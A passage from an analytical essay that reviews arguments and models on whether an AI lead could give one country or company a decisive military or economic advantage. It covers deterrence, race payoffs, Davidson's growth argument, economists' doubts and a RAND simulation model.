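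But they do not reject sabotage altogether, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. A delay of a few years would give people more time to make AI safe and to negotiate. That is a reasonable case for deterrence as a temporary measure, close to what Hendrycks and colleagues say they want. Their claim that such deterrence already exists is weaker, because it is true only if governments believe a strategic monopoly is possible and are willing to risk war over it.

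### Whether a lead of months would be enough

The best-known case for racing to build superintelligence is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that those who had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He thought a lead of even months could be decisive, because AIs doing research might compress decades of military progress into a few years. One of his comparisons was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years quickly defeated a large Iraqi army.

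To make a six-month lead worth 25 years of progress at the old rate, AI would have to make military research 50 times faster. The leader would also have to make most of that progress alone, because, as Kokotajlo points out, a lead in time shrinks if the follower speeds up too. It would have only those six months to build the new weapons in large numbers. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

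Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single step in AI would be enough to give one actor a decisive advantage. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, they argue, an actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. They give several reasons why a leader may find it hard to open such a wide gap. Rivals can resort to sabotage, train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. People generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale where 5 means protection against the best-resourced government spies.

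They acknowledge that an intelligence explosion could open the gap quickly. But it would also make the AI harder to control, and nobody gains a decisive advantage from a machine they do not control. That is a good reason for a government not to seek dominance, but it does not protect everyone else, because the AI might then have the advantage. They call their evidence inconclusive and lower their estimate of the expected benefit of racing only modestly, which seems about right.

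Katzke and Futerman take the opposite approach. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, but argue that this makes racing to build it a bad idea. If the United States believes superintelligence would be decisive, China could believe so too, and would have reason to attack American data centres before the United States finishes building it. The United States will lose its lead if Chinese spies can steal the technology, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be too close for either side to slow down for safety.

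Losing control of the AI would also be worse on this assumption, since the AI could by definition defeat the armies of great powers. And if the United States won the race, the few people in charge of the project would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which might make it much easier for them to overthrow American democracy in a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad winning the race would be. If the lone racer gets 9 instead of 2, the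 threshold rises to 50 per cent. A government confident that it could control the AI and keep its democracy would probably put its own payoff from racing alone closer to 9.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs are less favourable to restraint than they suggest. In the table that reflects their doubts about a decisive advantage, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, provided its rival holds back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing therefore never does worse than holding back, and sometimes does better. Their case for restraint depends on the further argument that racing makes a rival more likely to race, while a country that holds back can use deterrence or offer cooperation. The history of the bomb gives this argument some support, since the Soviet atomic programme was small during the war and Stalin made it a top priority two weeks after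 Hiroshima.

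## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that wanted to dominate by force today would have to get past its rivals' nuclear weapons. Tom Davidson's August 2025 essay for Forethought considers whether a country could instead gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing its economy until every other was tiny by comparison. Davidson calls his conclusions "lightly held" and sets aside the possibility of other countries going to war to stop the leader.

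### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, economies have doubled in size roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, it will still be eight times as large after both have doubled.

Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all physical and mental work. A country can now use extra output to build more machines but not more workers, whereas with AI it could build both. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that twice as many machines and AI workers can produce about twice as much using existing technology. They can also do more research, and the resulting better technology makes output more than double, which leaves more to invest in the next round. Erdil and Besiroglu find that output still more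 than doubles even though new ideas get harder to find, as long as the returns to research do not fall too steeply.

Davidson uses a simple equation for this kind of growth:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *k* measures the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger one grows at 10 per cent a year at first and the smaller one at 5 per cent.

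| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9.5 | 40 | 1.9 | 21 |

After ten years the larger economy would have infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can only apply until something such as a shortage of energy or materials slows growth.

The smaller economy in this example takes ten years to reach an output of 2, where the larger one began, and then follows the same path ten years behind. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the lead in time stays the same while the gap widens. In a more realistic example, Davidson supposes that the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's. At 3 per cent growth, that is a lead of about 14 years. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be about 128 times as large as the follower's.

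### Trading blocs and foreign suppliers

Davidson then considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, which the equation leaves out. Countries that trade freely share in one another's growth, so the larger trading bloc pulls ahead rather than the larger country. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with one another, they would outgrow it. It also could not demand better terms by threatening to stop trading, because it would be hurt most.

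A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might pass that threshold through its lead in AI, although his precedent, the rise in Britain's share of world output, took far longer than the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies could already pass it together. He estimates that the European Union produces about 15 per cent of world output, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5, which brings the total with the United States to 50.5 per cent.

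But such a narrow majority would take a long time to matter. At 3 per cent growth, a bloc with 50.5 per cent of output is only about eight months ahead of the rest of the world. If output later doubled every two years, an eight-month lead would make the bloc about 1.3 times as large as the rest. For the same lead to make it 128 times as large, output would have to double about every five weeks. The bloc would also lose its majority if almost any member left.

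The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Chipmaking depends on specialised firms in many countries, such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a break might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the American share unchanged. A leading country might accept this if it expected its economy to recover within months. It could also separate from its suppliers gradually, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that kept it on course to outgrow its trading partners.

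That reply depends on the damage being roughly equal. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and the others have 40. If a break cuts the leader's output to a fifth of its previous level and the others' to a half, the leader is left with 12 per cent of the original world total and the others with 20. A leader whose main strength is software could easily suffer more than countries that own most of the factories.

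### Why diffusion is the strongest objection

The third objection is that followers can copy the leader. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technologies that others had spent decades inventing. AI developers have copied one another too. Davidson points out that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it did better with more computing time to work on an answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

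He finds this objection the most convincing, partly because of where the world's factories are. Suppose American companies have AI that can design excellent robots. Most of the workers and machines that could build those robots are abroad, so the companies would earn the most by selling their AI's help to foreign manufacturers. German factories following the AI's instructions, for example, would make the first robots, and those robots would then build more in Germany. After several generations of robots, most of the new physical technology would be outside the United States, even though American AI had designed it.

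The American government could forbid these sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue, and Chinese companies might take their customers. Each American company would also have reason to resist the ban. When it sells a robot to a German firm, both firms gain. The sale also teaches the rest of the world something about making robots, which reduces America's future share of world output, but the seller has no reason to care about that.

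Davidson mentions that American companies might still come out ahead, for example by buying up foreign factories with their profits or instructing their AIs not to help customers copy American products. It is unclear whether they would manage either, and the German government could tax or seize any factory on its territory, whoever owned it.

### The next split

Davidson's last objection is that a bloc that outgrows the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 100 people had equal shares of world output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc.

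Davidson gives four reasons why potential members might join the bloc anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group inside the bloc could use to justify leaving the rest behind. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons the most compelling.

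### What Davidson concludes

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country (the United States or China) could probably outgrow everyone else, though this would take "a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether it would make that effort. Cutting off other democracies would make Americans poorer and conflict with many of their values. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try to outgrow the rest of the world. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would stop the leading country from reaching 90 per cent of world output.

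Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not be able to dominate it. In an exchange with Davidson, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot tell either country what to do because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have discussed this, but replied that such a large economic lead would probably eventually allow a country to develop the technology to prevent nuclear retaliation. If so, the leading country would still have to overcome nuclear deterrence, but growth may give it far more resources for doing so.

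### Unclaimed resources in space

Davidson also argues that a country might outgrow the rest of the world by using resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output enormously, if it did not run out of raw materials first.

How much this changes the balance of power depends on how countries divide the resources. If each takes a share in proportion to its economy, a country with 60 per cent of world output gets 60 per cent of the sunlight and is no further ahead than before. It could take more if the first to arrive can keep others out. Other countries would have good reason to resist this, unless the leading country could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

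A proportional division could still make a temporary lead permanent, because followers can copy a better solar panel but can't use sunlight that someone else is already collecting. This assumes the leader can keep defending its claims after the others catch up, which should be easier if it holds, say, 90 per cent of the energy.

### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all the world's mental work but still need factories and robots.

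Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. No company could buy half of that, but suppose one acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build copies of themselves, nine months before a rival matches its AI. If this capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in that time, more than the rest of the world has. If it doubles once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion.

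He later decided that he had started his calculation too early, because the company's AI would keep improving until its burst of software progress ended, and by then it might be able to design robots that multiply much faster. He still thought the company would probably not outgrow the rest of the world. In the scenarios he found most plausible, it would have a six-month lead and about $250 billion of physical capital, initially doubling every month. At a constant monthly rate, that capital would grow to $16 trillion over the six months, or 4 per cent of the world's total, so it would have to start doubling much faster for the company to overtake everyone else.

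The company would also need help from firms such as ASML. These firms could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-best AI company. The company's government would have strong reasons to step in, because factories on that scale could make weapons. Davidson thinks a company could outgrow the world but probably would not.

### Whether copying can keep up

Kokotajlo argued in the comments that Davidson had overestimated diffusion, because the people copying the leader's technology would work much more slowly than the AIs improving it. German engineers might need three months to take apart a new robot and learn to build it. If the leader's AIs make progress 100 times as fast as people used to, the leader would make 25 years of progress at the old rate in that time, and the copy would be obsolete before it left the factory.

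He also expected leaks to become rare, because once AIs do the research, no employee will understand the secrets well enough to sell them, and a human spy cannot join a team of AIs. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* similarly argues that nobody gained a decisive advantage in the industrial revolution because spies had decades and a whole economy to steal from. An AI company, by contrast, might need to protect its ideas for only a few years or months.

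Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies a product starts with more clues. He and Kokotajlo were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had such capable AI, while Davidson assumed that German firms could rent American AI or use somewhat worse Chinese AI.

Davidson then accepted that a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Germany, using Chinese AI, might not be able to copy the leader quickly enough. But he expected software progress to run out eventually, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building an economy of robots took many more years, followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo thought the leader might own more than half of the world's useful physical capital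 by then.

Kokotajlo suggested that a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly if it had over ten times as much computing power.

Kokotajlo's argument works best for a leader that keeps its most capable AI to itself. If several American companies compete to rent out theirs, a German firm can use one company's AI to copy another's robot faster than humans could. His argument therefore shows that a determined leader could block diffusion more easily than Davidson suggested, but the leader would still have to block it.

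### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

All of this assumes that growth will speed up a great deal, which Davidson acknowledges most economists do not expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual American growth of only 2.5 per cent. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

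The main reason for doubt is that production depends on many tasks, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still has to wait for the bricklayers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". They calculate how much total output would rise if machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of the economy:

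new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The parameter σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, and if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. If machines became infinitely good at mental work that accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

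Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Output then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. If 3 per cent of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

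These estimates rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and say when machines had taken them over, a method they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, predicts that automation will come sooner and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040.

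Davidson assumes AI that can do both mental and physical work, and Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth under that assumption. They disagree mostly about how soon automation could become that complete. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, which they define as growth of more than 30 per cent a year. They think regulation could prevent such growth, but probably only with lasting cooperation between many countries.

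In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about speed. In their model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. When they assume full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, output goes to infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

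How quickly AI can improve itself is also uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the effective supply of research labour 1.2 to 1.9 times. Any figure above 1 means fully automated research would accelerate. At these rates, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. But small experiments may not show what works in the largest models, and the supply of internet data may be too small to sustain even the current pace after 2028.

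*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of human researchers or of computing power for experiments could weaken the feedback. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that for progress to keep accelerating, AI must become both more efficient, so that more copies can do research, and able to do more of the work. Without gains in capability, the tasks that still need people hold back progress, and without gains in efficiency, the number of AI researchers stays fixed.

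Slower growth would greatly weaken the case that a leader could outgrow the world. At 10 per cent growth a year, output doubles about every seven years, so Davidson's 14-year lead would make the leader's economy roughly four times as large as the follower's, instead of 128 times. The gains would also spread if some tasks always needed people. In Jones and Tonetti's scenario where this happens, the share of income going to the owners of machines eventually falls to zero because the scarce human work becomes more valuable. Countries with many skilled workers could then charge the leader a high price for their work.

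But a country that wants power does not need to automate everything that counts towards GDP. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may go on doing for decades include running a kindergarten, playing professional sports and comforting a patient with dementia. Leaving these jobs to people would not delay a drone factory for long. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may also make attacks more damaging, because breaking one essential link can disrupt everything that depends on it. An AI that was superhuman only at software might add little to its owner's economy but still be able to cripple another country's banks.

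## RAND's model of when a lead compounds

Davidson's argument begins with the larger economy growing faster. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, asks whether a lead in AI could also grow between two economies that start out equally rich. What he calls a decisive economic advantage depends on whether the gap is widening rather than on how large it is.

### Four gaps and three equations

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each a country or a group of countries. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in any job, so a shortage of workers never holds back output. He compares the blocs on four things. Technology is how productive each worker is, human or AI. Deployment is how much work AI does across the economy. Hardware is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI, and capital is all other machines and buildings.

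Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader and the follower. A gap of 0 means that they are level, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. If *T*, *D* and *H* are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and *Y* is the gap in income per person, the gaps change each year as follows:

dT/dt = s₁ + λ₁T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

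dD/dt = s₂ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × (D − H, if D is larger than H)

dH/dt = s₃ + μY + λ₃H

The three *s* terms represent the leader's head start. These advantages, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation, come from outside the model and last only for a set period.

In the first equation, λ₁ measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. If λ₁ is negative, the follower copies the leader and catches up. A value of −0.14, for example, would halve the gap in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI faster than the follower can, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. The β term represents learning from use. A bloc that runs more AI gets more data and experience. The term depends on the smaller of *D* and *H* because a bloc learns nothing from AI that it lacks the hardware to run.

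In the second equation, ρ measures the effect of better technology on deployment, which rises because cheaper and more reliable AI has more uses. The λ₂ term, which is always negative in the simulations, reflects followers adopting AI too and the leader running out of new places to use it. The τ term slows deployment when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows.

In the third equation, μ measures how much of a lead in income goes into building more hardware. The λ₃ term, also always negative, reflects the follower building its own hardware.

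The income gap (*Y*) depends on the other gaps, with a weight of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on technology (*T*) and deployment (*D*) together. If investors respond quickly, the capital gap soon grows to match the productivity gap, and *Y* equals *T* + *D* as long as hardware is plentiful. If they respond slowly, the leader gets part of the benefit later. If *T* and *D* add up to 1, the leader is about twice as rich at first, and 2.7 times as rich once capital has caught up.

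### When a lead fades and when it grows

The simplest case is one in which the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly. Only two equations then matter:

dT/dt = λ₁T + βD

dD/dt = ρT + λ₂D

Suppose that λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, so each gap would close if it were the only one. The technology gap shrinks as long as *D*/*T* is less than −λ₁/β. The deployment gap shrinks as long as *D*/*T* is more than −ρ/λ₂. Both gaps can shrink together only if some value of *D*/*T* meets both conditions, which requires

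βρ < λ₁λ₂

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of copying and catching up. If the left side is larger, any initial lead grows, however small. If λ₁ is positive and λ₂ is negative, the lead always grows, because the right side is then negative and the left side is never negative.

For example, suppose the leader is 22 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment, a gap of 0.2 in each, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and both gaps shrink at 10 per cent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and both gaps grow at 10 per cent a year.

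| Years | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, β = ρ = 0.1 | The same, β = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.06 | 19 |
| 30 | 1.02 | about 3,100 |

Copying is equally strong in both columns. The lead grows in the second only because deployment and technology reinforce each other more.

The second column speeds up because the logarithm of the ratio grows exponentially, which makes the ratio itself grow much faster than exponentially. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this doubly exponential growth. Unlike the equation in Davidson's essay, it never reaches infinity on a particular date, but it soon produces absurdly large numbers. Forethought expects such growth in AI to end once developers can no longer shorten the time needed to build each new generation. Sytsma acknowledges in a note that if the follower caught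 up faster when it was further behind, fewer leads would compound, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap.

A lead can also grow when hardware is scarce. The leader then earns more, spends some of the extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it, and earns more again. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, and with fast capital it makes the lead grow when

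βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

If λ₁ is −0.1, λ₃ is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the right side is 0.015, so the lead grows if β is above 0.3. A shortage that slows the leader can also protect its position, because the follower has less money to overcome the same shortage.

Sytsma uses this to qualify the lesson many people drew from DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to match leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. Efficient methods may let a follower build equally good AI, but they do not give it as many data centres or an economy that uses AI as widely, so it could still fall behind in income.

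### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random. Each draw was independent, and every value within a range was equally likely.

| Parameter | Range | Evidence behind the range |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research |
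| λ₂, closing of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λ₃, closing of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| β, learning from use | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ, effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ, effect of hardware shortages | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
| μ, spending of extra income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's cloud spending to a wartime level of effort |

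The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its outside advantages fade. During the head start, each *s* term ranges from 0 to 1 a year. A one-year head start at 0.5 makes the leader's technology about 65 per cent better than the follower's, and a two-year head start at 1 makes it about seven times as good. Each simulation covers 20 years, and half have fast capital while the other half have slow capital.

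Sytsma counts a run as convergent if its parameters make gaps shrink. Among the other runs, he identifies those in which the leader becomes at least 100 times as rich as the follower within the 20 years. If the two start out equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. At that point, if the blocs have equal populations and the leader spends a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware budget for one year would equal everything the follower produces in ten.

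| Head start | Convergent runs, fast / slow capital (%) | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast / slow capital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 / 23.6 | 45.8 / 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 / 22.2 | 52.8 / 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 / 20.0 | 56.6 / 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 / 20.2 | 62.0 / 58.4 |

About a fifth of the runs converge, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mostly makes the eventual gap larger and hardly changes how often the gap grows. This result is largely built into the equations rather than a discovery about AI, because whether the gap grows depends on the λs, β, ρ and μ, and the length of the head start changes none of them. A long head start might matter more if it also let the leader buy up its suppliers or change the rules of trade.

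More than a quarter of the runs diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader in these runs is on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower. By the model's mathematical test, these leaders have a decisive economic advantage, although the gaps between many real countries are much larger. The share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap is therefore more informative than the share that diverge. It also does not depend much on the exact threshold, since lowering the threshold to fiftyfold raises the share by only about one percentage point.

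Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) have a positive λ₁, meaning that technology reinforces itself. Another 80 reach it through the hardware moat, and only two through learning from use without a hardware shortage. Sytsma says that leaders on this last path usually run short of hardware as they deploy more AI, after which the hardware moat takes over. The median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion take only three years.

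### What the percentages depend on

These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, and he presents them as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast. They don't mean that the leader in AI has a roughly even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival. The range that matters most is the one for λ₁, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. λ₁ is therefore positive in about five runs in eight, and those runs assume an intelligence explosion from the start. With the other ranges he uses, all of them must diverge.

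The following percentages are rough calculations from the published counts, not figures in the report. Five-eighths of the 4,000 runs, or 2,500, had self-reinforcing technology, and a hundredfold gap appeared in about 1,942 of them (78 per cent). It appeared in 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so (about 5.5 per cent). If only one run in ten had assumed an intelligence explosion, the same rates would have produced a hundredfold gap in about 13 per cent of all runs instead of 51 per cent.

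Even the 5.5 per cent figure depends on guessed parameter ranges. β and ρ each average 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25, while λ₁λ₂ is at most about 0.11 when both are negative. Average learning from use therefore outweighs the fastest copying in the range, unless hardware runs short. That fastest copying takes about 2.3 years to halve the technology gap, which would be too slow if rivals can reproduce a new AI technique within months.

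The upper limit of 0.50 for λ₁ is also questionable. Sytsma starts with an estimate that improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a gain of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. If only the leader had automated research, and it made this progress four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of this matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which leaves about 0.53, rounded down to 0.50. The assumption that a quarter survives copying is a guess about diffusion, the main point in dispute.

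This calculation also doesn't seem to match the equation that uses it. The calculation gives the amount by which the gap widens each year, but λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 1.65 times as good as the follower's, a gap of 0.5. If the gap widened by 0.5 a year, the leader's technology would be about 245 times as good after ten years. With λ₁ at 0.5, the gap would instead grow to 74, and the ratio between the two technologies would have 33 digits. The top of the range therefore implies much faster growth than the estimate behind it, which probably makes hundredfold gaps too common among the explosive runs.

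How often a simulation should assume an intelligence explosion depends partly on empirical evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. A rough calculation from reports by AI engineers puts the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The paper also finds that this figure has been rising recently and does not rule out that it will soon pass 15 per cent.

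But accelerating progress would not necessarily make λ₁ positive, because λ₁ describes the gap between leader and follower, not the leader's speed. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* gives the example of a company that uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower that gets access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop the earlier models. Self-improvement would then help the follower more than the leader. This would happen only if the leader let rivals use its best model, and Whitfill thinks developers are more likely to keep their best models for themselves.

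Whether a lead compounds may also depend on which part of AI development speeds up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion in software alone would by default concentrate power in one country or company, while one that also required better chips and more factories would spread across many countries and industries. A software explosion would probably mean a positive λ₁. The broader kind might mean fast progress everywhere and no growing gap, since the leader would depend on suppliers elsewhere.

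### What a follower can still do at a fivefold gap

For the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, Sytsma also tested whether the follower could have prevented it. In these tests, the follower does nothing until the leader is five times as rich, then adopts one of two policies and keeps it for the rest of the 20 years.

The first policy, "full-stack denial", is meant to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of chips and other hardware. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. The second, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of foreign markets through technical standards and purchasing rules, which weakens the loop between use and technology. For each policy, the changes in the strong version are one and a half times as large as in the medium version, and those in the weak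 version are half as large.

| Policy and strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, runs with an intelligence explosion (%) | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

When strong denial fails to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one. The second group contains only about 80 runs, so its percentages are much less certain.

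Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion partly because the model assumes denial has a small effect. Even the strong version lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, which leaves a run with a λ₁ of 0.25 at 0.19, so technology continues to reinforce itself. A policy that cut λ₁ by 0.3 would look far more effective. The simulation shows that small reductions in λ₁ cannot stop a strong feedback loop, but it does not establish how large a reduction a real government could achieve.

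Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial works about a quarter of the time if the follower starts early, and much less often later. It fits the other runs less well, because in those strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. A follower that could act either early or forcefully, but not both, would therefore need to know whether its race included an intelligence explosion.

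These results also fit poorly with Sytsma's definition, under which a leader has a decisive economic advantage only if the follower can no longer restore the balance. In most of the runs without an intelligence explosion, denial prevents a hundredfold gap even after the leader has become five times as rich, and Sytsma says it can return the system to convergence. By that definition, many of those leads were growing but not yet decisive.

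In the model, the follower also gives up nothing by adopting its policy, and the leader does not respond. American controls on chip exports work in the other direction, with the country that is ahead restricting one that is behind. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could perhaps restrict the leader if it controlled something the leader needed, such as ASML's machines, but otherwise it might have little to withhold.

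### What the model leaves out

Sytsma lists many simplifications, which bias the result in different directions. Assuming that AI can replace every worker probably makes gaps grow too early in the model, because a lead in deployment produces a smaller lead in income while some work still needs people. This effect would weaken as AI took over more of the economy. Sytsma shows that replacing this assumption does not rule out a decisive economic advantage, and warns that doing so could widen the gap in some cases and narrow it in others.

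Fixed parameters probably also exaggerate the largest gaps. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer whose computing budget grows 3.6-fold each year with one that always spends $1,000. The difference in their models' prediction errors grows at first, then shrinks as more computing power brings smaller improvements. A technology gap in Sytsma's model never faces such diminishing returns, and a positive λ₁ stays positive for all 20 years. The shrinking difference in error does not show that incomes would converge, however, because even a small difference could be worth a lot of money.

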